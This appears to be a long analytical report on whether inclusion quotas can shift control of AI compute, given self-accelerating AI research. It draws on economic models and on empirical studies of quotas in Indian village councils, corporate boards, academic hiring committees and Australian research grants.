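That compute appears to be scarce. In August, new security rules forced OpenAI to restrict work on its Astra models, and the chips allocated to them for one kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models immediately took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If this is typical, companies with automated researchers would still want as many chips as they could get, and the company with the most compute would get the most out of those researchers.

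Davidson is less worried about bottlenecks than he used to be. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Davidson takes it to show that extra AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of research before compute became a limit. This would rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but he points out that bottlenecks could still appear later. He considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

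Some methods also bring large gains only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If many discoveries are like this, AI can't keep speeding up its own development for long without more chips. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small because of how companies seem to measure their progress. It could still matter a great deal for the gap between leaders and followers, since a small developer that learned such a method would gain little from it.

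### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most striking sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a sample of its own code kept out of their training. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing these figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

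*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures. From 2022 until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

However, OpenAI may only look as if it is accelerating because it is making up for a long delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use a large amount of compute that it hadn't been able to exploit before. The post offers this as the default explanation and doesn't claim to have proved it. The explanation fits an observation about the same figures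 by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

The measurements may also be partly at fault. Mowshowitz reports a concern that they don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

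Pretraining is also only part of how models improve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall ability, while o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This stage greatly improved OpenAI's models during years when their pretraining loss barely changed.

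Broader measures of ability don't show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's hypothesis about why. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a gain in prediction may not show up as an equal gain in test scores. METR proposed this in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For now, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that one part of OpenAI's work has sped up, but not that AI progress as a whole has sped up nearly as much.

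### Does the speed-up stay with the leader?

Scores for overall ability did accelerate earlier. Epoch AI dates the change in its index to April 2024 and connects it with the arrival of reasoning models. Programming agents were too weak then to have caused the acceleration.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Its models began to improve about twice as fast, and it moved ahead. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. If AI agents had caused a second, separate acceleration, a company that went through both should now be improving about four times as fast as before. Instead, each company's progress seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have learned to use large-scale reinforcement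 learning later than OpenAI did.

This analysis is informal and based on sparse data. If nostalgebraist is right, what looked like AI accelerating its own development was partly a follower adopting OpenAI's method, and OpenAI lost its lead through this diffusion.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the other interpretation, though it is hard to check because METR wasn't allowed to publish most of the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the assessment's main chart and suggested that Anthropic's progress looks like a single jump with its Mythos model, followed by improvement about 1.6 times as fast as before. Rivals can erase the lead from a jump by making the same discovery, whereas a lasting increase in speed would widen the lead every month until rivals sped up too.

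Both kinds of speed-up have so far reached more than one company, so the technology gap between the leading developers doesn't yet seem to be self-reinforcing. There is a stronger case that λx is positive for the gap between these developers and everyone else, because the leaders use their unreleased models for research and can run them on far more chips. But outsiders can't see how much those models help, and the record of public models is too short to settle whether λx is positive.

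The leaders might also choose to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. Pachocki later proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only after they have got better at understanding and monitoring their models. A leader that stopped at such a limit would give its rivals time to catch up.

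But that pause might narrow the lead less than it seems to. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports working on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Lorica explains that companies held back by a limit on pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could spend the time looking for better ways to train. The company with the best automated researchers would probably use that time best.

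## What can an inclusion quota change where advantage compounds?

A quota gives people positions, but the feedback loop that keeps leading AI developers ahead depends on chips and money. Much therefore depends on whether the people who gain those positions decide where the chips go. For example, suppose that organisations run by members of an underrepresented group hold 10 percent of all AI compute. A quota then gives the group 40 percent of the seats on the industry's boards and research committees, and total compute grows by 50 percent a year.

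If the seats give the group no say over compute, and new chips go to organisations in proportion to what they already have, the group's share stays at 10 percent. If a rule instead reserves 40 percent of new compute for the group's organisations, its share rises. For example, if total compute grows from 100 units to 150 in a year, the group gets 20 of the 50 new units, which brings it to 30 units, or 20 percent of the total. At the same growth rate, it has about 36 percent after five years. This rule is a resource set-aside, and it would have the same effect if nobody from the group held a seat.

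Seats might also steer part of the new compute. Let g be the yearly growth of total compute and c the fraction of new compute that seats steer. Assume that this fraction goes to each group in proportion to its seats and that the rest follows existing holdings. Then the gap between the group's share of seats and its share of compute shrinks every year to this fraction of its former size:

(1 + g(1 − c)) / (1 + g)

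| How much new compute the seats steer | Group's share after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A tenth | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| Half | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| All (same result as reserving 40%) | 20% | 36% | 39% |

Rules about new compute have a large effect when compute grows fast, because the existing stock soon becomes a small part of the total. If compute grew by 10 percent a year, reserving 40 percent of the additions would bring the group's share to 21 percent after five years. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI compute, the share would reach 31 percent after one year. Replacing old chips also raises the group's share. If a fifth of the original stock wears out in the first year of the example and its owners replace it, the same rule brings the group to 24 percent after that year instead of 20.

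Taking the reserved compute from the companies that earn most from it might slow growth, though. Suppose the rule cuts growth from 50 to 25 percent a year. After five years the group has 92 units, compared with 76 if there had been no rule and no slowdown, but everyone else has 213 units instead of 683. The case for such a rule therefore depends partly on how much it slows growth.

People in ordinary research jobs probably control very little compute. A researcher may run large experiments, but the company chooses the projects, and its directors have a duty to the company, not to an outside group. An executive who signs chip contracts or an official who awards public computing time can direct far more compute. A quota for ten such posts might therefore shift more compute than a quota for ten thousand research jobs.

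### Quotas in a growing network

In this example, a seat doesn't come with any compute. Researchers have studied quotas in more detail in networks, where the resource is connections to other people and a place comes with some of those connections.

*Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017) adds two groups to the preferential-attachment model, in which newcomers tend to link to members who already have many links. A number h between 0 and 1 sets how much newcomers favour their own group. At 0.5 they ignore group membership, and at 1 they link only to their own group. The chance that a newcomer links to a particular member is proportional to that member's number of links, multiplied by h if the two are in the same group or by 1 − h if they aren't.

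In simulations, a minority making up 20 percent of the network had less than 20 percent of the links whenever people moderately favoured their own group, because it had to compete for newcomers with a majority that was larger and included more of the popular people. When everyone linked only to the other group, the minority had more than 40 percent of the links, because the whole majority was choosing among few people. Karimi and colleagues found similar patterns in real data, including citations between two branches of statistical physics. Physicists mostly cited their own branch, and the smaller branch had far fewer of the top-ranked papers than its size would suggest.

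The table below uses the attachment rule to show what a quota for newcomers might do in a network where the minority starts with 20 percent of the links. The last two columns give the share of newcomers' links that go to minority members already in the network.

| Whom newcomers prefer | Minority newcomers who pick a minority member | Majority newcomers who pick a minority member | Links to the minority if it makes up 20% of newcomers | Links to the minority if a quota raises this to 50% |
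|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (h = 0.5) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Their own group (h = 0.8) | 50% | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| The other group (h = 0.2) | 6% | 50% | 41% | 28% |

Neuhäuser, Karimi and colleagues (2023) simulated the longer-term effects in *Improving the visibility of minorities through network growth interventions*. Their networks grew first without intervention, then with a quota for newcomers, a change in whom people link to, or both. They measured the minority's share of the 100 members with the most links. Even an extreme quota did not change this share when people ignored group membership in choosing their links. A quota raised the share when people favoured their own group, but lowered it when they favoured the other group, because the minority newcomers then gave their links to the majority.

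A quota fails under neutral linking because it changes who arrives, while most people at the top of the ranking arrived long before. The newcomers' links raise the minority's share of all links, but the newcomers don't reach the top. Even when people favour their own group, most of the help goes to minority members who are already popular, and those who came in through the quota gain much less.

A quota may raise a group's standing only if its members support one another, but that support can increase the group's disadvantage while it is small. *Stronger together?* (Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi, 2024) shows that, in a model without preferential attachment, stronger preference for one's own group widens a minority's disadvantage in links if the minority makes up less than 25 percent of a large network. Suppose a network has 200 minority and 800 majority members, and the minority's own-group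 preference rises by 0.1. Each minority member gains about 20 links within the group but loses 40 with the majority, a net loss of about 20, while each majority member loses 10.

When the minority is 300 of 1,000 members, the same change takes about 5 links from each minority member and 15 from each majority member. The gap narrows, but the minority still loses links. The majority starts to lose more than the minority at the 25 percent threshold, but by Oliveira and colleagues' equations, a minority gains links from favouring its own members only when it is more than a third of the network. A quota that takes a group from 10 to 20 percent may therefore leave it losing links when it favours its own members, while one that takes it to 40 percent doesn't.

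Neuhäuser and colleagues simulated quotas for women in the real network of collaborations between physicists from 1940 to 1970, when no such quotas existed, and found that they worked best when they began early. This makes sense because an early quota covers most of the people who will ever join. If a field grows to 10,000 members, a quota that starts after the first 1,000 applies to 90 percent of them, and one that starts after 8,000 applies to 20 percent. The finding comes only from simulations, which assume that physicists would have kept choosing collaborators in the same way under a quota.

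A minority's growth may depend heavily on which positions its first members get, as it does in the model in *The dynamics of diversity on corporate boards* (2024). If prominent people also attract more attention, a bias in who becomes prominent has "devastating effects on the path to equality". The paper recommends judging a quota both by its numerical target and by whether it removes that bias. For example, a quota that fills junior places might meet its target without changing who holds the prominent positions.

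### Why chips are different from links

Links and chips both tend to go to those who already have many. But each link connects two members, so a newcomer to a network has links from the first day, whereas a new employee brings no chips. Links in these models also last forever, while chips age and each year's purchases are large compared with the old stock. Latecomers with enough money therefore have a better chance of overtaking the leaders in compute than latecomers in the network have of reaching the top 100.

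Favouring one's own group is also harder when allocating compute than when choosing collaborators. A scientist needs only time to collaborate with a colleague from the same group, but needs control of a budget to give that colleague chips. Nobody else can use those chips at the same time. Investors are the closest equivalent of the people who choose links in these models, because they control budgets and can favour founders like themselves. The effects of a quota for partners at investment firms might therefore be closer to the network results than those of a quota for researchers.

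*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the computer science coauthorship network* simulated new collaborations between disadvantaged computer scientists and researchers at top-ranked institutions. These collaborations made the disadvantaged scientists more central in the network and, for those still doing a PhD, improved the predicted rank of the department that would later hire them. A real collaborator at a rich university might also share computing time, which would make the connection worth more than the simulation suggests. But top departments have a limited number of jobs, so the prediction can hold for a few students and still fail if a programme gives every student the same help, because they would then compete with one another.

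### When mixing groups is enough

The most hopeful theoretical argument for inclusion without transfers comes from Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi, in *Group Inequality* (2014). They imagine two groups with the same abilities, employers who don't discriminate, and people who can borrow whatever they need for training. The groups can still stay unequal, because people find it easier to acquire a skill when more of those around them have it. A person's exposure to skilled people is

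exposure = η × skilled share of own group + (1 − η) × skilled share of the whole population

where η measures how segregated people's social networks are. Suppose that half of the richer group and a tenth of the poorer group are skilled, and the poorer group is a tenth of the population. If η is 0.8, members of the poorer group have an exposure of 17 percent and members of the richer group 49 percent. If η falls to 0.2, the figures are 39 and 47 percent.

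Bowles, Loury and Sethi show that when these peer effects are strong, segregation can keep the groups unequal indefinitely. Enough integration makes the unequal outcome unstable, and the groups can then become equal without transfers of money. Smaller steps toward integration may leave the inequality in place. A quota that mixes people at work or university could provide some of this integration, but only if people from different groups learn from each other.

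Equality doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. If the poorer group in the example were 60 percent of the population, reducing η from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise its exposure from 13 to 23 percent but lower the richer group's from 45 to 31 percent. Bowles, Loury and Sethi find that integrating a small disadvantaged group can make it easier for both groups to acquire skills, but that integrating a large one can leave the population with fewer skilled people. This matters for AI because underrepresented people are a small minority in some settings and most of the world's population in others.

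Their argument works better for AI skills than for compute. Each generation has to learn its skills anew, so a skills gap between two groups can disappear once young people in both grow up with similar opportunities. A company, however, keeps its chips, customers and contracts from one year to the next. Companies also can't always borrow what they need, and a start-up that can't raise the few billion dollars needed for a frontier model can't replace that money with more contact with people who have one.

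Even if a quota ended every form of exclusion, the excluded group's companies would catch up proportionally without further help only if returns to size diminish. If companies' growth is proportional to their size, or faster than proportional, the group's companies would still need extra resources.

### Do preferences encourage people to gain skills?

Loury's earlier work on quotas was less hopeful. Coate and Loury (1993) asked in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* whether a temporary quota can permanently change what employers believe about a group. In their model, employers can't see who is qualified for a better job, only each worker's group and an unreliable test result. Workers decide beforehand whether becoming qualified is worth it, and they are less likely to do so if they expect employers to turn them down. Employers' low opinion of a group can then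 prove correct even though the groups started out the same.

In the simplest version of their model, a test result can be pass, unclear or fail. Suppose qualified people pass half the time, unqualified people fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. Employers lose four times as much by promoting an unqualified worker as they gain by promoting a qualified one, so they want to be at least 80 percent sure that a worker is qualified before promoting them.

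If employers accept unclear results from the majority, a qualified member is certain to get the job and an unqualified one has a 20 percent chance. Becoming qualified is then worth 80, and 80 percent of the majority do it. As a result, 91 percent of majority members with unclear results are qualified, so accepting them pays off. If employers reject unclear results from the minority, becoming qualified raises a member's chance from zero to only 50 percent, and only half of the minority do it. As a result, 71 percent of minority members with unclear results are qualified, so rejecting them also seems justified.

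Now suppose a quota makes employers promote both groups at the same rate, which is 84 percent for the majority. If the minority is a tenth of the workforce, employers lose least by promoting minority members who failed the test. At first they have to promote 60 percent of those who fail. Qualifications are then worth much less to the minority, and only 32 percent acquire them in the next round. Employers respond by promoting more minority members who fail, and the qualified share of the minority eventually settles at 20 percent. The two groups hold the better job at the same rate, but the minority is less qualified than it was before the quota. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

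The same quota works under other conditions. Suppose the job is worth only 50 to a worker and a bad promotion costs the employer no more than a good one earns. Before the quota, 40 percent of the majority and 25 percent of the minority are qualified. The quota raises the minority's share to 32 percent, then 35, and finally 40. Employers then no longer have a reason to treat the groups differently, so the improvement lasts after the quota ends.

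Coate and Loury offer a rough rule that a quota will remove the stereotype if the test is a weak measure of who is qualified, or if the average worker would not find the skill worth acquiring even with the strongest incentive. Frontier AI research probably meets the second condition, because very few people would find it worthwhile to train for such a job, whatever their odds of getting one. So a quota in that field is more likely to encourage people than to make them complacent. The rule may apply less well to routine technical jobs that most applicants could train for.

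The groups may also start out unequal. If becoming qualified is harder for the minority, for example because of worse schools, a modest preference can widen the skill gap where employers' standards are already lenient, but narrows it where they are strict. Hiring at the leading AI developers is very selective, which again favours a quota. But the cost of learning is also part of the problem for people who can't afford to train or test a model, and giving students computing time would reduce it directly.

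Coate and Loury generally prefer to reward disadvantaged workers who get the better job, because this always makes skills more valuable to them. A subsidy for the employer can backfire in the same way as a quota. But rewarding workers doesn't help a group that employers never promote. Nobody in the group will train for the job, however large the reward, because nobody expects to get it. A quota seems to be the only one of these policies that could help them, which is the paper's strongest argument for one.

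### What happened in the laboratory

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, tested the theory with 90 students in Melbourne. The students played members of the disadvantaged group, and a computer played the employers. In each round, a student saw a randomly chosen cost of investing in a skill and decided whether to pay it. The experimenters introduced a quota after 10 rounds and removed it 15 rounds later. The students weren't told that the experiment concerned discrimination, and they saw the quota only as a change in their chances of getting the better job.

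| What the theory predicts from the quota | Predicted share investing before, during and after | Actual share before, during and after |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting improvement | 10%, 40%, 40% | 45%, 51%, 48% |
| A small, temporary improvement | 10%, 20%, 10% | 41%, 36%, 31% |
| A temporary decline | 40%, 20%, 40% | 59%, 46%, 48% |

The students invested more than the theory predicted in every case. Investment also tended to fall over the rounds, so the averages alone can be misleading. After allowing for this trend and for the random costs, Feltovich and colleagues found that the quota increased investment in both cases where the theory predicted an improvement and had no significant effect where it predicted a decline. Removing the quota caused no lasting drop in investment in any of the three cases.

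That result is more favourable to quotas than the theory, but the finding that the quota did not reduce investment is doubtful. Investment fell from 59 to 46 percent in that case, and a simpler analysis that left out the drift found it significantly higher before the quota. The finding therefore depends on an estimate, from only 10 earlier rounds, of how investment would have drifted without a quota. An earlier experiment by Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) also reproduced most of the hopeful outcome but not the patronising one. Neither experiment is much evidence about people who spend years acquiring a skill. The computerised employers in the 2013 experiment also kept a fixed low opinion of the group before the quota, even where they were set to assume that 10 percent of the students would invest and more than 40 percent did. The experiment therefore can't show whether employers who learned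 from the students' choices would have dropped the stereotype without a quota.

### Could places lead to resources later?

An inclusion quota doesn't redistribute chips, but its supporters can argue that it will eventually lead to redistribution. Each step in this argument is plausible but depends on something a quota doesn't guarantee. Supporters can say that leading developers overlook able people, who will do good work once they have the equipment. Those people will ask different research questions and build different products, and once they have experience and standing, they will press for wider access to compute.

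An inclusion quota can help a laboratory hire talent it has overlooked, but it can't by itself replace training that people didn't get, so the right size of a quota depends on why people are missing. Suppose a laboratory hires 150 researchers from two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 excellent candidates. If it overlooks one group, it hires 100 excellent researchers and 50 weaker ones from the other. A quota of 75 places for the overlooked group lets it hire 150 excellent researchers. But if poor access to compute has left that group with only 20 excellent candidates, the same quota gives the laboratory 95 excellent researchers, fewer than it would hire without a quota. A quota of 20 places would give it 120.

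When a quota does bring in better people, the laboratory gets most of the benefit first, and if it already leads, it may pull further ahead. The benefit is most likely to spread if some of these people leave. Researchers from leading developers have raised billions of dollars for new companies, largely because of their reputations, and a quota could give more people the chance to earn one. Starting a company is the most direct way for someone with a place at a laboratory to get compute of their own, but only a few will do it, and they will need investors to treat them like earlier founders. If investors are biased too, the group the quota is meant to help will face the same penalty outside the laboratory.

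People from places or communities that AI serves badly don't all want the same things, but they may notice problems that others miss. They could persuade a company to collect data in more languages or test its models on different patients. This would give people outside the company a larger share of AI's benefits without reducing the company's share of compute.

The number of people needed to change an agenda depends on what they want to change. Oliveira and colleagues cite experiments in which a persistent minority of about 25 percent overturned a group's established convention, and studies suggesting that women need about 30 percent of leadership positions to change an agenda. Participants in those experiments mainly wanted to agree with one another, so they lost little by switching once enough others had. Compute is harder to share because every hour given to one project is taken from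 another. A group with 40 of 100 votes loses a contested decision if the other 60 stay united, and needs 11 of them to win. A majority is easier to form from 40 votes than from 10, but an inclusion quota for staff doesn't give the group any votes.

**Pressure for access.** People inside a company learn how it allocates compute, and they can tell the public or the government what a fairer arrangement might look like. They may also lose interest in changing a system that now treats them well. The sociologist Philip Selznick called bringing outsiders into an organisation to head off a threat to it "co-optation". In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public development agency, he distinguished sharing real power from sharing only its appearance. Established farming interests did change the agency's policies, but they had political power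 before the agency let them in. A group that depends on its new seats for influence can't count on the same result.

Delay matters less if compute is still growing fast. In the invented example, suppose the quota changes nothing for five years, and the people in the seats then win a rule that reserves 40 percent of new compute for the group. The group's share stays at 10 percent until the rule begins, then reaches 36 percent five years later. If yearly growth in compute falls from 50 to 10 percent when the rule begins, the share reaches only 21 percent. The political route therefore has the best chance of raising the group's share while companies are still buying huge numbers of new chips, which is also when they have the most to lose by giving some of them up.

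## What have quotas and set-asides achieved outside AI?

In 1993, the Indian state of West Bengal reserved a third of the seats on its village councils for women. Women won 36 percent of the seats in that year's election, but only 196 of the 3,324 councils chose a woman as chief, the only full-time post and the only one with much power. In 1998, the state began to reserve a third of the chiefs' posts too. Researchers have since studied quotas in politics, companies and universities, and the effects they found depend a good deal on whether the reserved places came with control over money.

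### Women in charge of village budgets

West Bengal officials chose which chiefs' posts to reserve by listing the councils by serial number and taking every third one, which was effectively random. The reserved councils should therefore have been much like the others beforehand, so Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, could attribute later differences in spending to the reservation. They surveyed 161 councils in one district of West Bengal, 54 of them reserved, and 100 hamlets in a poorer district of Rajasthan, 40 of them under a reserved chief. Each council covers about 10,000 people and decides where to put wells, roads and other public works, mostly with money from the state.

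| Result about two years after the election | Post reserved for a woman | Post not reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired per village, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired per hamlet, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Roads in good condition, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Roads in good condition, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |
| Councils with an informal school, West Bengal | 67% | 82% |

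The evidence on roads is the most convincing. In West Bengal, women did much of the paid work on roads and asked the council for them more often than men did. In Rajasthan, men travelled far to find work, and it was men who asked for roads. Roads were better under women chiefs than under other chiefs in West Bengal and slightly worse in Rajasthan, so in both states spending moved towards what women wanted.

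The women had less schooling than other chiefs in West Bengal (7 years against 10), and none had been chief before. Forty-three percent said their husbands helped them, while 13 percent of chiefs in unreserved councils had help from a spouse. But if the husbands had been making the decisions, the money shouldn't have moved towards women's requests. A chief has no veto and needs a council majority, so even partial control of a budget seems to have mattered.

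Later studies of Indian councils are less encouraging. Pranab Bardhan, Dilip Mookherjee and Monica Parra Torrado (2010) found no sign that reserving the post of council chief for women brought more anti-poverty benefits to disadvantaged households in 89 West Bengal villages. In *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (2013), Thad Dunning and Janhavi Nilekani found that reserving the post for disadvantaged castes and tribes did little to change who received jobs and benefits. They attributed this to political parties, which tie a chief to supporters from several castes, so a chief who controls the money may still depend on others for the post.

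### What remains when the reservation ends

The reserved posts rotate, so a council that had to elect a woman in one election may be free to elect a man in the next. At first, women mostly lost the post once it was no longer reserved. Of the 60 chiefs in the Rajasthan sample who held unreserved posts, only one was a woman, and she hadn't held a reserved post before.

*Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) covers the 2008 elections for unreserved chiefs' posts in six districts of West Bengal. Women won 11 percent of these posts in councils with no history of reservation, and 18.5 percent in councils where the chief's post had been reserved for women for the previous two terms, or ten years. The true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 16 percentage points. A single reserved term brought no clear gain. In one district, women's share of open council seats also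 rose from 4.9 to 10.7 percent after two reserved terms, though only 20 councils had that history.

Voters' beliefs may explain the delay. In a survey of about 13,000 villagers, men rated the first woman chief in their council lower than men elsewhere rated their chiefs, but this gap was gone by the second reserved term. Beaman and colleagues also had villagers judge an invented leader. The description was the same each time, except that the leader was a man in half the cases and a woman in the other half. Men in councils where the post had never been reserved for a woman thought the man more effective, while men in the other councils saw no difference. Even there, both men and women still said they would rather have a male leader.

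The advantage mostly passed to women who had not held the reserved posts, instead of building up in one person's career, because voters in this district rarely re-elect anyone. Only 5.6 percent of chiefs kept their post in 2003. The advantage may also have reached the next generation. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study in the same district, found that the gap in schooling between teenage girls and boys had closed where the chief's post had been reserved twice.

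### Seats on company boards

Norway passed a law in late 2003 requiring each sex to hold at least 40 percent of board seats at public limited companies, and nearly all of them had complied by 2008. A company's board hires the chief executive and approves large decisions, but the executives control most of the budget from day to day.

Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, used national records of pay and education to see who had benefited, partly by comparing companies that had to add many women with those that had to add few. The new women directors were better qualified than the women who had served on boards before the law, and the pay gap between men and women on boards narrowed. There were no detectable gains for other women in the same companies or for women with similar qualifications outside the boardroom, and the law didn't lead more young women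 to study business. Only a few hundred companies had to comply, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Agata Maida and Andrea Weber found in *Female Leadership and Gender Gap within Firms* (2022) that Italy's board quota put many more women on boards but didn't raise women's share of top executives or top earners over the next four years.

Some of the new seats also went to women who already had one. *For the Few Not the Many?* (Seierstad and Opsahl, 2011) mapped the network of Norwegian directors and found that a small group of women had come to hold seats on several boards, while men still chaired most boards. A company that needs a woman director quickly has good reason to pick one with board experience, so a quota can create cumulative advantage on a small scale among the people it helps.

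Spain's quota covered candidates for local councils but not the councils' leaders, and its results look a lot like West Bengal's before 1998. From 2007, parties in towns of more than 5,000 people had to give each sex at least 40 percent of the places on their candidate lists. In *Can Gender Quotas in Candidate Lists Empower Women?* (2021), Manuel Bagues and Pamela Campa compared towns just above and below that population. More women won council seats in the towns with the quota, but over three elections they were no more likely to become mayor or lead their party, and the towns' budgets didn't change noticeably.

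### Women who judge other candidates

Several countries have set gender quotas for the committees that decide academic careers, hoping that women on these committees will help female applicants. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, tested this with about 100,000 applications to qualify as a professor in Italy and Spain. Both countries had picked the 8,000 evaluators at random from lists of eligible professors, so some candidates faced more women than others by chance alone.

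Women succeeded slightly less often than men with similar publications, by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. Adding a woman to the committee didn't help them. In Italy, an extra woman on a committee of five widened the gap by somewhere between 0.4 and 3.3 points. In Spain, an extra woman on a committee of seven could have narrowed the gap by up to half a point or widened it by up to one point. Committees with more women didn't choose better researchers either, judging by publications before the decision and, in Spain, after it as well.

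The Italian committees published each member's vote, and those votes help explain the result. Women were only slightly more favourable to female candidates than their male colleagues were, and the difference could be due to chance. But the men became harder on female candidates once a woman joined the committee. Women were rarely in the majority, so they usually couldn't outvote the men.

France went further in 2015 and required hiring committees at public universities to include at least 40 percent of each sex. Deschamps (2018), in *Gender Quotas in Hiring Committees*, studied 455 committees at three universities and compared fields that had to add women, such as mathematics, with fields that already had enough, such as biology. After the reform, women did worse in the fields that had to change. They fell in the committees' rankings by as much as if their h-index, a measure based on how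 many much-cited papers a researcher has, had dropped by four standard deviations. The size of this figure depends on how much the committees cared about the h-index. If they hardly cared, even a small bias would be equivalent to a huge drop.

The estimate for jobs is easier to interpret. According to Times Higher Education's *French female recruitment quotas backfire after male 'backlash'*, Deschamps calculated that the universities would have hired 38 percent more women without the quota. This evidence is weaker than the Italian and Spanish evidence because no lottery decided which fields were affected, and something else may have changed for women in those fields after 2015. But the drop in women's hiring was concentrated in committees headed by men, which is consistent with the Italian votes. Deschamps (2024) reached the same conclusion in the journal version.

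Nobody knows why the men reacted this way. In Stockholm University's *Study Reveals Gender Quotas in Academic Hiring May Hinder Women's Chances*, Deschamps suggests that they may have felt accepting the quota entitled them to vote as they liked, or may have expected the women to favour other women and voted to offset this. They may also have resented the quota, but resentment can't fully explain the reaction, since Italian men reacted to women who were chosen for the committee by random draw.

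Reserving committee seats can even take research time away from the people it is meant to help. Deschamps estimates that serving on a hiring committee takes about a week. If women make up 20 percent of a field and must fill 40 percent of its committee places, they must serve, on average, about 2.7 times as often as men. Committee service counts for little when they apply for promotion.

*The Backlash of Gender Quotas* lists at least a dozen studies that found harmful side effects of quotas in elections, boardrooms and hiring committees. One of them, by Beaman and colleagues, also found that women did better after two reserved terms, so the list isn't a count of failures.

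### Reserving the grants themselves

Australia has applied a quota to research funding. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) awards five-year Investigator Grants, which pay a researcher's salary and research costs. The average grant was A$1.8 million in NHMRC's *2026 Investigator Grants Outcomes Snapshot*. Between 2019 and 2021, men received about 35 percent more of these grants than women and 67 percent more money, according to BiotechDispatch's *Federal government to set gender targets for major NHMRC research program*. Earlier targets had helped at junior levels but not at senior ones. Since the 2023 round, the council has aimed to give women and men equal numbers of senior "Leadership" grants and to equalise success rates at the junior levels.

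The rule worked immediately in the narrow sense that women received more money than men overall for the first time since the scheme began (NHMRC 2023). But most of the change in the number of senior grants seems to have come a year earlier, in the 2022 round. For that round, the council raised the share of the Leadership budget set aside for additional grants to women from about 8 to 20 percent (NHMRC 2025). The table compares the 2022 and 2025 rounds, using figures from NHMRC's *Text descriptions of graphs on the Gender Equity 2024–25 Report Card*.

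| Leadership level | Women, 2022 | Men, 2022 | Women, 2025 | Men, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 (most senior) | 15 | 26 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 51 | 55 | 53 | 54 |

The rule applies to the three levels together, so the council can meet it while men still win twice as many grants as women at the top level, if women win enough grants at the lower two. If those women keep their grants and move up, the gap at the top may close in time, but it hadn't begun to narrow by 2025.

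The earlier gap probably didn't arise because panels rejected women more often. Kingsley, Slavich and colleagues (2025) analysed Australia's national competitive grants from 2000 to 2020 and found that men's and women's applications succeeded equally often. Women led fewer grants because fewer women worked in research, especially at senior levels. A critic could conclude that the rule corrects a bias that didn't exist. The rule's supporters could answer that women had left research over many years for lack of secure funding, and that equal treatment of those who remained would not fix that.

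It is not yet known whether the Australian grants will help their winners get further grants. Early funding made Dutch researchers more likely to compete again, so the women who won in 2023 may well win more grants later. But their grants run for five years, and few of them will have applied for another yet. The effect on research would also be hard to measure, because the council applied the rule to the whole country at once and left no comparison group.

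### Reserving radio spectrum

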